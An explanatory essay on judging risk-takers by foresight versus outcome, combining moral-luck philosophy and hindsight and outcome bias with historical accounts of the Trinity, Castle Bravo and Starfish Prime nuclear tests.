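# Judging people who took technological risks: foresight, outcomes and the standards of the time

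## What does it mean to judge a risk-taker by foresight or by outcome?

New technologies often endanger people who had no say in their development, and courts, official inquiries and later generations then have to judge those who accepted the danger on others' behalf. The scientists and officials who ran nuclear weapons tests in the mid-twentieth century are a well-documented case, and the developers of artificial intelligence may become another. Such a judgment can depend on what the risk-takers knew or could have known when they acted, what then happened, and whether they are held to the moral standards of their own time or those of the people judging. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have each worked on part of the problem in their own terms. Because these terms overlap, it helps to apply them all to a single invented case.

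Archer and Boyd are test directors. In the same year, each detonates a new nuclear device at a remote site, some distance from a settlement of a hundred people. Both have the same weather records and advice, which indicate a one in a hundred chance that the wind will turn after the detonation and drop enough fallout on the settlement to kill everyone there. They wait for the same forecast, clear the same ground, post the same observers and go ahead for the same reasons. The wind holds at Boyd's site and nobody is harmed, but it turns at Archer's and all hundred people in the settlement die.

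An observer who read both files the night before would have had no reason to judge one director more harshly than the other. Each test had a 0.01 probability of killing a hundred people, so each had an expected toll of one death. The next day, one test killed a hundred people and the other killed no one. If a hundred directors each ran one test of this kind, and the winds were independent, the probability that at least one settlement died would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and no one could have known beforehand which director would be unlucky.

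Judging Archer *ex ante* means judging him by what he could have known before he acted, while judging him *ex post* means judging him with knowledge of what followed. An ex ante verdict has to be the same for both directors because they could have known the same things. Ex post verdicts on them may differ, but don't have to.

What Archer could have known includes what he believed, what was in his files whether or not he read it, and what a reasonable inquiry would have found. An ex ante judgment can therefore be harsh on a director who sincerely thought his test was safe, if a forecaster's warning letter lay unopened on his desk. The judgment excludes anything nobody could have discovered until later, such as a property of the device that the physics of the day did not predict.

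The philosopher Thomas Nagel drew the same line in *Moral Luck* (1979) for choices whose results are uncertain. We can make one kind of assessment in advance, but another has to wait for the outcome, because the outcome settles what the person has done. He added that a verdict based on the outcome is more than a mood brought on by success or failure, since anyone can work out beforehand how it will depend on the result. On the night before the test, Archer could have written down how he ought to be judged if the wind held and how he ought to be judged if it turned, and the wind then only decided which verdict applied.

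### Wrongness, blame, liability, regret and history

Someone who asks how we should judge Archer may be asking whether it was wrong to fire the device, whether Archer is to blame, whether he owes the survivors' families anything, what he should feel, or what a historian should write about him.

An act is *wrong* if nobody should have done it, and a person is *blameworthy* if he deserves blame for doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) distinguishes judgments of whether actions are right or wrong from judgments of responsibility and blame, and distinguishes both from judgments of character and of states of affairs. All four kinds of judgment apply to Archer's case. The deaths are a terrible state of affairs however carefully he acted. Whether he should have fired, whether he deserves blame for firing, and whether he is a callous man are separate questions.

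An act can be wrong even if nobody is to blame for it. Suppose the true odds of disaster were one in three, but a clerk had altered the wind records and neither director had any reason to suspect it. Someone who judges by the true odds will conclude that both tests were wrong, but may still blame neither man. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments made the same distinction in its *ACHRE Report*, the findings of the US government's inquiry into radiation experiments from 1944 to 1974. The committee evaluated the experiments themselves and also considered what might lessen the blame on people and institutions that had done wrong.

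*Liability* concerns who has to make good a loss. It differs from blame because a legal system may demand payment from somebody who took every care, a rule that lawyers call strict liability. Nagel remarked that such a rule may have its uses in law while seeming irrational as a way of judging persons. Archer's test left bereaved families with a claim on somebody, perhaps on the government that employed him. Boyd's test left no loss to make good. The two directors can therefore differ in what they owe even in the eyes of someone who blames them exactly alike, or who blames neither. (Boyd may still owe the settlement something, such as an honest account of the risk it ran.)

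Anyone who reads about the deaths can wish they had not happened, but Archer can also think that it would have been much better if he had acted otherwise. The British philosopher Bernard Williams called this *agent-regret* and distinguished it from a bystander's regret. It calls for its own kind of expression, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of being willing to compensate the person one has harmed. It does not imply fault. On Nagel's account, a person wholly without fault who causes a death will feel terrible but will have nothing to reproach himself for. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* looks to tort law (the law of compensation for civil wrongs) and restorative justice for ways that other people can respond to such a person without blaming him. Boyd has no deaths to regret, so he has less to prompt him, though he might still regret having gambled.

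A historian also has to describe what each man did. Archer's test killed a hundred people, and nothing like that is true of Boyd. One way to record this difference without prejudging the blame comes from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who separated the *scope* of a person's responsibility (the things he is responsible for) from its *degree* (how responsible he is). Archer's responsibility has the wider scope, but that alone does not settle whether it is also greater in degree.

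Boyd may not appear in the history at all. His test was a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but, through luck, did not. His instruments recorded nothing unusual, and people seldom go back after a successful test to ask how likely harm had been.

### Ignorance, negligence and recklessness

Both directors knew what the wind might do but not what it would do. *Factual ignorance* can mean not knowing what one's act will do or not knowing what it may do. The second kind is usually the one that matters when people judge a risk-taker, since almost nobody who takes a risk knows how it will end.

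*Moral ignorance* is not knowing that an act of a certain kind is wrong. Suppose Archer and Boyd sincerely but mistakenly believed that a government may expose a hundred of its citizens to a one-in-a-hundred chance of death without telling them. They would then have known every relevant fact, but not that exposing people in this way was wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether moral ignorance excuses people as factual ignorance does.

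Both kinds of ignorance affect how we classify a person's fault. *Recklessness* means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. *Negligence* means failing to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed or guarded against. The *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal statutes, defines both more strictly. Under the code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", whereas a negligent person should be aware of such a risk but is not. In either case the lapse must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so everyday carelessness does not qualify.

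Archer and Boyd both knew the odds, so they were reckless if the risk was unjustifiable. If the test was important enough to justify the risk, and they had taken the precautions it called for, they were neither reckless nor negligent. The Code's definitions set no percentage for an unjustifiable risk. They direct a court to weigh the nature and degree of the risk against the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the person. A one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a settlement might therefore be unjustifiable for a demonstration to visiting dignitaries but arguable for a test on which a country's defence depended. A case of negligence would be a third director, Cole, who fires the same device without ever asking for the wind records.

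Cole is negligent regardless of which way the wind blows. Under the Code, recklessness and negligence are states of mind defined in relation to the risk, so a person can be reckless or negligent even if no harm follows. Harm is a separate requirement for offences whose definitions include a result, such as a death.

### Moral luck, hindsight bias and outcome bias

A relative of one of the dead, a juror, and an auditor who reviews test directors' decisions might all read about the tests and think worse of Archer than of Boyd, but for different reasons.

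The relative accepts that the odds were one in a hundred and that Archer decided as carefully as Boyd, but she thinks he deserves more blame because a hundred people are dead. Her view implies that there is *moral luck*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia defines it, moral luck exists if someone can be correctly judged for something that depends on factors beyond their control. Nagel's own definition was looser and covered any case in which people go on morally judging someone for what lay outside his control. Hardly anyone denies that people do this, but philosophers disagree over whether they are ever right to.

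The relative's view conflicts with the *control principle*, the claim that people can be morally assessed only for what depends on factors under their control. It implies that nobody should assess two people differently if, like the two directors, they differ only in ways that neither could control. Archer and Boyd differ in *resultant luck*, luck in how an action turns out once the agent has done all that was in his control. Nagel listed other kinds of luck, including luck in the circumstances a person faces. A colleague with the same attitudes might have no such test on his record only because the laboratory never sent him to a test site.

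The juror, by contrast, reads how many people died and thinks that the chance of disaster must have been nearer one in ten, and that anyone could have seen it coming. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more probable or foreseeable once one knows that it happened. By her estimate, Archer imposed an expected toll of ten deaths, where the evidence supported one. She may then call him reckless by applying a sensible standard to the wrong probability. Philosophers and psychologists have often discussed such judgments under the heading of moral luck, but Kneer and Skoczeń traced some of their severity to this kind of shift in perceived probability in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*.

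It is sometimes reasonable to estimate a higher risk after a disaster than before it. Suppose an investigator had believed beforehand that there was one chance in ten that the forecasters had misread their records, and that if they had, the true chance of disaster was one in five. The deaths should then raise his suspicion of a misreading from 10% to about 69%. It would be hindsight bias, though, to conclude without looking that the danger had been plain from Archer's file. In the example of Archer and Boyd, we are told what the evidence showed, but a real inquiry has to reconstruct it, usually from papers written by people who didn't know which of them would matter.

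The auditor correctly accepts that the probability was one in a hundred, but when he tries to grade how well each director decided, he gives Archer the lower mark. He shows *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate the same decision, made on the same information, as worse when it turned out badly. In the classic study of this bias, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), subjects understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker.

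Moral luck is thus a thesis about what people deserve, and it may be true or false. Hindsight bias is an error about how likely something was, and outcome bias is the effect of knowing the outcome on how people rate a decision. A person can accept moral luck and commit neither bias. The relative, for example, can blame Archer more than Boyd while granting that he estimated the risk and reasoned about it as well as Boyd did. Someone else can reject moral luck on principle and still misremember the odds after learning the death toll. A survey could not settle whether the thesis is true, because even if everyone graded Archer below Boyd, that would not show that he deserved the lower grade.

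### Whose standards apply

Judges who agree on the evidence and the outcome may still disagree about which moral standard to apply. Suppose that Archer and Boyd ran their tests in 1953, when conscientious officials thought it acceptable not to warn the settlement, and that most people now would think it unacceptable. *Retrospective moral judgment* is the moral assessment of past acts and people by later generations. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments described the central difficulty of such judgment as a choice between evaluating the past by standards that seem valid today but may not have been widely accepted then, and using those that people widely accepted at the time.

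This choice is independent of the one between foresight and outcome. A historian can judge Archer ex ante by the standards of 1953, asking whether a decent official with his file would have fired. She can keep the same file and apply present standards, in which case the silence towards the settlement may count equally heavily against him and Boyd. Or she can take the hundred deaths into account under either set of standards. People who complain that a verdict on the past "uses hindsight" often mean that it applies later values, which is different from using later facts.

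If present standards are the right ones, then the officials of 1953 were ignorant of a moral truth. Their ignorance may affect how much blame they deserve without making the silence any less wrong. The phrase "our standards" also needs care, because Americans disagreed about ethics in the committee's own day. The committee called this the problem of value pluralism, since a public body judging the past could seem to impose one moral outlook among many.

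## What did nuclear testers know before they acted?

Unlike Archer, real test directors worked from estimates that were sometimes wrong, and much of the surviving paperwork was written after the explosion, when its writers had to explain what had happened. Three American tests still left enough records to try judging the people involved by what they knew beforehand: Trinity, the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945; Castle Bravo, the largest the United States ever set off, in March 1954; and Starfish Prime, a shot in space in July 1962. The danger that mattered had been identified before each test, but someone other than the person who raised it had reasoned that it was tolerable.

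### Trinity and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

Some physicists on the wartime bomb project asked whether a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction that burned the whole atmosphere. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide fast enough. At ordinary temperatures they never do, because both are positively charged and repel each other. But a nuclear explosion heats the surrounding air enormously, and the physicists wondered whether any fusion it started might heat the neighbouring air enough to fuse too, so that the reaction would spread by itself.

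In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few theorists in Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. By the traditional account, the group settled the question quickly and spent the rest of its time on the hydrogen bomb, which depends on fusing light nuclei. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, decided to press on for fear that German scientists would build a bomb first, and meanwhile to calculate the risk of igniting the air and sea. In a 1991 interview, quoted by the user undefined314 on Physics Forums, Bethe recalled that Teller gave the problem to Konopinski at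 Los Alamos, and that Konopinski and a colleague showed ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

The fullest written calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Los Alamos issued it in 1946, after the Trinity test. It is good evidence of how the theorists reasoned, but not of how much of the reasoning they had finished by July 1945.

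Konopinski, Marvin and Teller approached the question by comparing the energy gained with the energy lost. Nuclei fuse in very hot air, and the products transfer energy to surrounding nuclei, which pass some of it to the much lighter electrons. Electrons emit radiation, called bremsstrahlung, when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes the hot region.

Each nitrogen nucleus gains energy at the rate ½*n*⟨σ*v*⟩*Q*. Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit volume, *Q* is the energy that one reaction releases, and ⟨σ*v*⟩ is the reaction's cross section (the effective target area that one nucleus offers another) multiplied by the speed of approach, averaged over all collisions. The reaction can spread only if this gain exceeds the rate at which each nucleus loses energy through radiation. Both rates are proportional to *n*, so whether the gain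 exceeds the loss depends on the temperature and not on the density of the air.

No one had measured the cross section for a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei, so the three physicists followed a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every reaction produced 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) and that all of this energy stayed where it was released. They set the cross section at two barns, about the full geometric size of the colliding nuclei (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In one version of the calculation they kept it at two barns even at low energies, where repulsion would hold most nuclei apart. The measured cross sections for reactions of neutrons and alpha particles with nitrogen peaked at about an eighth of a barn.

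Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, falls as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. They called this decrease "disquieting".

A bomb would also have to heat a pocket of air with a radius of about 57 metres, because fusion products would escape from a smaller one before giving up their energy. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air, and by their estimate at most about 1% would. Trinity released about as much energy as the complete fission of little more than one kilogram. In larger volumes, escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and take energy from them, which would stop the burning within a few hundred metres.

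LA-602 did not completely rule out the spread of burning. Its argument covered a simple flat wave, and the three men granted a remote chance that some less simple form might sustain itself. They also considered hydrogen, since an explosion over the ocean would raise clouds of steam, and concluded that it would add little. But they warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might shake the earth and contaminate the air on a catastrophic, worldwide scale. They thought a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because less of its energy goes into radiation. Writing a year after the first test, they called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

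Theorists had recently been badly wrong about another reaction that nobody had measured. In 1943 a team at Purdue University measured the fusion of deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and found it so likely that Bethe for a time did not believe the result. Later measurements at Los Alamos put its cross section at a hundred times that of two deuterium nuclei. The cause was a resonance, a near match of energies that makes a reaction far more probable. Chadwick and colleagues judge that nobody could have predicted it before measuring. A similar surprise was less likely with nitrogen. Quantum mechanics limits how large a single resonance can be, and the limit falls as the colliding nuclei get heavier and faster. For two nitrogen nuclei at several MeV, it is far too low for one resonance to raise the total cross section much above the nuclei's geometric size. The assumed cross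 section of two barns was therefore close to the maximum, and the theorists could tolerate not knowing the true figure.

None of this gives a probability. The number most often attached to Trinity, three chances in a million, comes from elsewhere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the Compton story to a 1959 feature by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. In Nautilus's retelling, Compton decided that the project should proceed only if the calculated chance of catastrophe was below three in a million, and the estimate allegedly met that test. The figure was therefore a threshold, not a result. It was published fourteen years after Trinity and came from an administrator who had not done the calculation, and nothing in LA-602 corresponds to it. It also fits badly with Bethe's recollection and with the view,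 quoted by Inside Science, that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Someone who meant that would not accept any threshold above zero, unless he used three in a million to mean "none".

Taken literally, a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to an expected toll of about 7,000 deaths, not counting anyone unborn. Archer's expected toll was one. It would therefore matter a good deal if the test's directors had knowingly accepted such odds, and the evidence that they did is a magazine article. They more plausibly accepted the chance of a mistake in an argument that the test would come nowhere near causing ignition, and no document from before the test gives a figure for that chance.

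The Trinity scientists could have waited for better measurements, but the war made delay seem a serious drawback, even though Germany, the original reason for haste, had surrendered in May. They fired on 16 July 1945. Estimates of the yield over the following decades ranged from about 18 to 21 kilotons of TNT, according to *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021). The explosion did not ignite the atmosphere, though how much that proves about the risk is a separate question.

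### Castle Bravo: the error in the yield

In November 1952 the United States tested Mike, an experimental fusion device, at Eniwetok Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons (million tons of TNT equivalent), but it weighed 80,000 pounds and needed cryogenic cooling, so no aircraft could have carried it. The following August the Soviet Union tested a smaller fusion device that a bomber could carry. The American government responded with an emergency programme to produce a deliverable weapon, and the first test of Operation Castle, codenamed Bravo, was the programme's most important step. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) is the most detailed account and draws on the records of the task force that ran the test. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body.

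Bravo's designers expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and 5 to 6 according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The device yielded 15 megatons, two to three times as much. The usual explanation involves its fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Unlike Mike's fuel, it needed no refrigeration, but it contained no tritium, which deuterium needs to fuse readily. The bomb therefore had to make tritium from the lithium as it exploded.

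According to Brookings, the scientists behind Bravo had not realised how much its lithium fuel would add to the yield. The designers counted on lithium-6, which splits into tritium and helium when a neutron strikes it, but only about 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, the common natural form, which slow neutrons do not split. A fast neutron can break it into tritium, helium and another neutron. The fusion of deuterium and tritium releases very fast neutrons, at about 14 MeV, so once the fuel was burning, the lithium-7 began to supply tritium too. Each split also released a neutron that could strike more lithium or split uranium elsewhere in the device.

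Whether the testers should have realised this depends on what physicists had measured. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports that significant interest in how lithium reacts with 14-MeV neutrons arose only in 1953, probably in part because few laboratories had a source of such neutrons. One of the first peer-reviewed papers on these reactions came out on 1 March 1954, the day of the test. It gave a cross section of 50 millibarns for one possible route from lithium-7 to tritium, about a seventh of the modern value, although it covered only a single channel of the reaction. Physicists in the field therefore thought lithium-7 would contribute something, but much less than it did.

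After the test, Los Alamos re-examined the lithium-7 reaction and had a new estimate by July. Bates and Chadwick report that it relied mostly on measurements that already existed. This is the strongest evidence that someone could have found the error in time, but it is not conclusive, because people look harder at old data when they know that something has gone wrong and roughly where.

The designers' best estimate was badly wrong, but they had also calculated an upper limit at the request of the task force's scientists. On 18 February 1954 they sent it by radiotelegram to Alvin Graves, the task force's scientific director, and William Ogle, who led its scientific group. Kunkle and Ristvet report that this limit was about 15 megatons, which the designers described as "not expected" but to be "allowed for in safety considerations". The task force's rule was to protect equipment against the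 most probable yield and people against the largest possible one. In December 1953 Ogle had already ordered aircraft to keep a distance suited to a limit of his own, higher than 15 megatons. The designers' upper limit was about right, and it matters more than their best estimate in judging the safety of the test.

### Castle Bravo: the decision to fire

Fallout might have reached inhabited islands even without Bravo's larger-than-predicted yield. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a smaller explosion would also have sent fallout there, because the height and shape of the cloud depend only weakly on yield. A later Castle shot of about 7 megatons produced a cloud 45 miles across within ten minutes, compared with 75 miles for Bravo. They call these sizes "not greatly different", but the larger cloud covered almost three times the area. They also note that every Castle shot at Bikini Atoll left measurable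 contamination at Rongelap, an inhabited atoll to the east. Their argument makes it likely that Rongelap would have received fallout at the predicted yield, but it does not show how much, and measurable contamination may be far from harmful.

The Bravo device stood on an artificial islet on Bikini's reef, and its fireball coated some ten million tons of pulverised coral in radioactive material and carried it aloft. The wind at each height moves such debris as it falls. Forecasters assumed that particles fell at 5,000 feet an hour and used the wind at each level to trace where debris from directly above the device would land. They called the resulting line on the map the hotline.

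They then assumed that the source was a cylinder 15 miles across that reached up to the base of the stratosphere, which lies at about 60,000 feet in the tropics. They expected much of the debris to rise higher and stay there, as fine dust from the eruption of Krakatoa had in 1883. They thought that by the time it came down, it would have spread widely and lost most of its radioactivity. The Mike test seemed to support this view, since careful searches had accounted for only about 5% of its debris.

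The forecasters knew that they had few data on large surface explosions, and they added three margins of safety:

- They counted as dangerous the fallout of the first twelve hours, where experience favoured six.
- They considered particles down to 70 micrometres across, where earlier work had stopped at 100. This doubled the area of the danger zone.
- They widened the zone by 15 degrees on each side to allow for spreading, where the accepted figure was 10.

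All three margins enlarged the answer within the same picture of the cloud. None allowed for a cloud of a different shape.

The real cloud rose to more than 115,000 feet and spread over the base of the stratosphere until it was about 100 miles wide. It held coarse grains that fell quickly, and some that reached Rongelap were half a millimetre across. Winds measured 45 minutes before the explosion imply that the hotline came within 45 miles of Rongelap. Debris from a cylinder with a radius of seven and a half miles would have fallen well short of the atoll, but the real cloud had a radius of about 50 miles and reached over it. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was landing on the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll.

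On 31 March Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the public that the wind had not followed the forecast and had carried the fallout over the islands. The task force's commander, General Percy Clarkson, protested to the commission, and he and Graves recorded in April that the wind forecast had been essentially correct. In the upper levels that mattered, the wind had differed from the forecast by about ten degrees, in the wrong direction but within the normal error. If Strauss had been right, the test would have resembled Archer's, in which the odds were good but the outcome was bad. On the task force's own account, its commanders had been wrong about the odds, because the fallout forecast relied on mistaken assumptions about the cloud.

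Kunkle and Ristvet reprint the record of the last full weather briefing, held at midnight, less than seven hours before the explosion. Winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet were light and variable. To be pessimistic, the forecasters assumed that these winds would blow at ten knots from the west, towards the atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik. They calculated that fallout would take 12 to 15 hours to reach Rongelap and concluded that none should arrive. The commanders discussed Rongelap by name. The common charge that they knew the wind was blowing towards the islands and fired anyway is true of these lower winds, but debris that started there sank into the trade winds within an hour or two and drifted back towards Bikini. The fallout that did the harm came from much higher up.

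Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, warned Graves in July 1953 that the stratospheric part of the cloud might produce fallout. The task force's weather officer, Commander Elbert Pate, argued instead that debris would stay trapped in the stratosphere, so planners could relax the rule on wind direction. The planners refused because nobody had proved the trapping. But they left the top of the cloud out of their fallout map, reasoning that a particle falling from the stratosphere at 5,000 feet an hour would take more than twelve hours to reach the ground and would lose most of its danger on the way. That reasoning holds for fine dust but not for coarse grains, which fall faster. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that Plank's point had come to seem academic.

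Pate also warned, in a report of June 1953, that large explosions might set off typhoons. This was the loudest warning of the period. Plank and Graves rejected the idea, Clarkson withdrew the report that December, and a study of the Castle shots found no resulting storms. Someone who searches the files today for the person who was right will pick out Plank's letter, but Graves had to weigh it among other warnings, at least one of them mistaken, without knowing which would matter.

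Lieutenant Colonel Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer, claimed afterwards that the danger had been easy to see. He wrote that if the task force had scaled up the fallout from a small surface explosion in Nevada, it would have found the islands inside the danger zone and would not have gone ahead with the test. But Kunkle and Ristvet point out that naval scientists had done that scaling months before the test, from a yield of 1.1 kilotons, and their map showed the inhabited atolls well clear of hazardous fallout. Even with the actual winds, Lulejian's method puts the islands in danger only if one adds the fallout from the head of the cloud, which he believed was negligible. His claim looks like hindsight bias. However, his error does not explain why the task force, which distrusted the trapping theory, made no plan in case it was false.

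The planners had alternatives. For the Mike test in 1952, they had admitted that they did not know how fallout from such a blast would behave, and had moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. For the Castle tests, they resolved to make every effort to avoid evacuations. They cited Mike's missing fallout, and military budgets had shrunk. They also ruled that no shot should go ahead if it would endanger populated islands, so the islanders' safety depended on the forecast alone.

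The testers could also have fired Bravo somewhere other than on a reef. They fired four of the six Castle shots from barges to reduce local fallout, because barge shots throw up fewer large solid particles. Bravo had to be on land because its purpose was to provide measurements, and some instruments needed fixed vacuum pipes thousands of feet long. Dropping it from an aircraft would have cut the fallout dramatically, but planners thought this would ruin the measurements, and the director of Los Alamos disliked the idea of a bomber taking off near Honolulu with an experimental device that lacked a weapon's safety features. They had less choice about timing. Wind charts compiled later show that 1 March was one of the two best days of that month. The 27th or 28th of February would have been somewhat better, and the device was ready, but Clarkson had orders not to fire before 1 March. Graves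 complained about this afterwards.

About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and the Navy had to evacuate three atolls. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat 80 miles east of the test site about an hour and a half after the explosion. According to the Nuclear Museum, all 23 crew members were exposed, and one died several months later. The official history of the test series, published by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, confirms that some of the people exposed had acute radiation effects.

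Kunkle and Ristvet wrote partly to rebut what they call the legend of Bravo, and their institutions were successors to those that ran the test. They acknowledge that the task force kept such thorough records partly to protect the government against legal claims. Their account deserves scepticism where it finds the task force reasonable, and more trust where it presents documentary evidence that embarrasses the task force, such as the decision against evacuation and Plank's letter.

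### Starfish Prime and the satellites

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The testers already knew that an explosion at that height could add to the radiation around the Earth. The physicist Nicholas Christofilos had proposed that the planet's magnetic field would trap electrons from a high-altitude explosion in a shell, and in 1958 the military confirmed this with three small shots over the South Atlantic, in Operation Argus. It was still uncertain how strong a belt a far larger device would make and how long it would last.

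In the spring of 1962, President Kennedy told reporters that James Van Allen, who had discovered the Earth's natural radiation belts, did not expect the planned nuclear test to affect them. Some astronomers abroad, including Bernard Lovell in Britain, objected before the test that nobody could be sure.

Starfish Prime created an intense belt of electrons, part of which lasted for years. The electrons damaged the solar cells and electronics of satellites that passed through the belt. Several satellites in low orbit failed in the following weeks and months, including the American Transit 4B and TRAAC, and Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, was seriously damaged. Telstar 1, a communications satellite launched the day after the test, stopped responding to commands in November and failed for good in February 1963. Soviet high-altitude explosions that autumn had added to the radiation in Telstar's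 path, so Starfish Prime was not solely responsible for its failure.

Argus helped the forecasters about as much as the small Nevada shot had helped the planners of Bravo. Its devices yielded one or two kilotons each, so to predict the effects of Starfish Prime, the forecasters had to extrapolate to a yield almost a thousand times larger, and to a different height and magnetic latitude. The testers could have started with a smaller device, or waited until satellite operators had some protection against the electrons. The harm this time was to satellites rather than people, and some of the satellites belonged to other governments or companies.

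### Unknowable, unchecked and accepted

Few of the facts that mattered in these three cases were unknowable beforehand. The best candidate for an unknowable fact is how the cloud of a multi-megaton surface explosion distributes its radioactive debris. Scientists first measured this directly in 1956, when they flew aircraft through such clouds and found the head far more radioactive than the stem. A forecaster in February 1954 could not have looked this up, and a better search for debris from the Mike test would have given him only part of the answer.

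Before the Castle Bravo test, the testers could have recognized that they did not know how much fallout would come from the wide head of the cloud. Photographers had recorded the spread of Mike's cloud for an hour, and Plank had raised the possibility of fallout from its head. Kunkle and Ristvet concede that the forecasters had not adequately considered what might fall from the stratosphere. The forecasters could have checked this, since analysts exposed the danger within a week of the explosion by redrawing the danger zone with the wide head included. The testers could perhaps also have anticipated the lithium-7 reaction, which Los Alamos was able to estimate within months from mostly existing data. The strength of the Starfish belt was uncertain in advance, but Argus had shown that a belt would form, and the testers could have worked out what a pessimistic estimate meant for each satellite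 then in orbit.

The physicists at Trinity never measured the nitrogen reaction either, but they knew this and had calculated what would happen if it were about as strong as it could be. The planners of Bravo likewise set an upper limit of 15 megatons on the yield, but they did not work out a similar bound for the shape of the cloud.

The testers knowingly accepted some risks. The physicists accepted that their ignition argument might contain a mistake. At Bikini, the planners chose a land shot for its measurements, knowing it would produce more fallout than a barge shot, and they accepted a wind forecast with a normal error of about ten degrees. They also decided not to evacuate the people of the nearest atolls, although a ship could have taken them away beforehand, as one had taken the people of Ujelang in 1952. Evacuation would have protected them from errors in the predicted yield, wind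 or cloud, without anyone having to know in advance which prediction would be wrong.

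## Does a bad outcome make a risk-taker more blameworthy?

If the high-altitude winds over Bikini on the day of the Bravo test had strayed just as far from the forecast in the other direction, the islanders of Rongelap would probably have received smaller doses. General Clarkson and Alvin Graves would have made the same decision on the same evidence. Whether they would then have deserved less blame is an example of the problem that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel raised in two 1970s papers, both called "Moral Luck". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Williams later wrote that he had expected the phrase to suggest an oxymoron.

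### Control and four kinds of luck

Nagel started from Immanuel Kant's claim that a good will keeps its full worth even if bad luck stops it from achieving anything. Kant would presumably have said the same of a bad will, so a good outcome could not make a reckless act less blameworthy. This view rests on the control principle, that people can be judged only for what they control. Everyday excuses seem to support it. If a woman steps on your foot and you learn that someone pushed her, you stop blaming her.

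Ordinary judgements also break the principle all the time. Nagel described a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. The driver will blame himself for the death. If no child had appeared, he would have had only a small lapse to blame himself for, though his negligence would have been the same and he has no control over where children run. Nagel observed that in such cases people seem to multiply the fault by the seriousness of the result. They can't be doing so literally, because a harmless result would then remove all blame, and Nagel accepted that people still reproach drunk drivers who get home safely, only much less.

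The wind that separated Archer from Boyd is a case of resultant luck. Nagel distinguished three other kinds:

- *Circumstantial luck* is luck in the situations a person faces. Nagel compared people who behaved badly in Nazi Germany with someone who would have done the same but had moved to Argentina on business in 1930.
- *Constitutive luck* is luck in one's temperament and capacities. Archer did not choose to be born sanguine.
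- *Causal luck* is luck in how earlier events determine what one does, which is the old problem of free will.

Circumstantial luck matters a lot in judging weapons scientists. A physicist can refuse to join a weapons laboratory, so his circumstances are partly his own doing. But he does not control whether his country is at war, whether his speciality turns out to be useful, or whether anyone asks him. Many physicists who would have gone to Los Alamos were too young in 1943 or lived in the wrong country, and nobody now debates their guilt.

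Nagel thought that applying the control principle consistently would leave nothing to judge. Suppose we ignore the results of Archer's test and judge only his intention. He formed that intention because the laboratory sent him to the test site, which was circumstantial luck. If we judge his character instead, much of it came from his genes and upbringing. Even his act of choosing has causes he did not choose. The area of responsible action shrinks to what Nagel called "an extensionless point". Nagel did not conclude that the principle was false, because it seems right in new cases as well as in those that first suggested it. He believed that the problem in a sense has no solution.

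Hales (2019), in *Moral Luck and Control*, objects to how philosophers define moral luck. They assume that the more control someone has over an event, the less chancy it is. Hales argues that some cases of moral luck don't fit, because the person has a great deal of control over a chancy event or little control over a near certainty. He concludes that either moral luck does not exist or everyone has misunderstood it. He accepts that Nagel's drunk drivers fit the usual pattern. Archer and Boyd fit it too, since the wind was both chancy and outside their control.

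### The case for blaming Archer and Boyd equally

If the control principle is true, the two directors are equally blameworthy. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why so many people feel otherwise.

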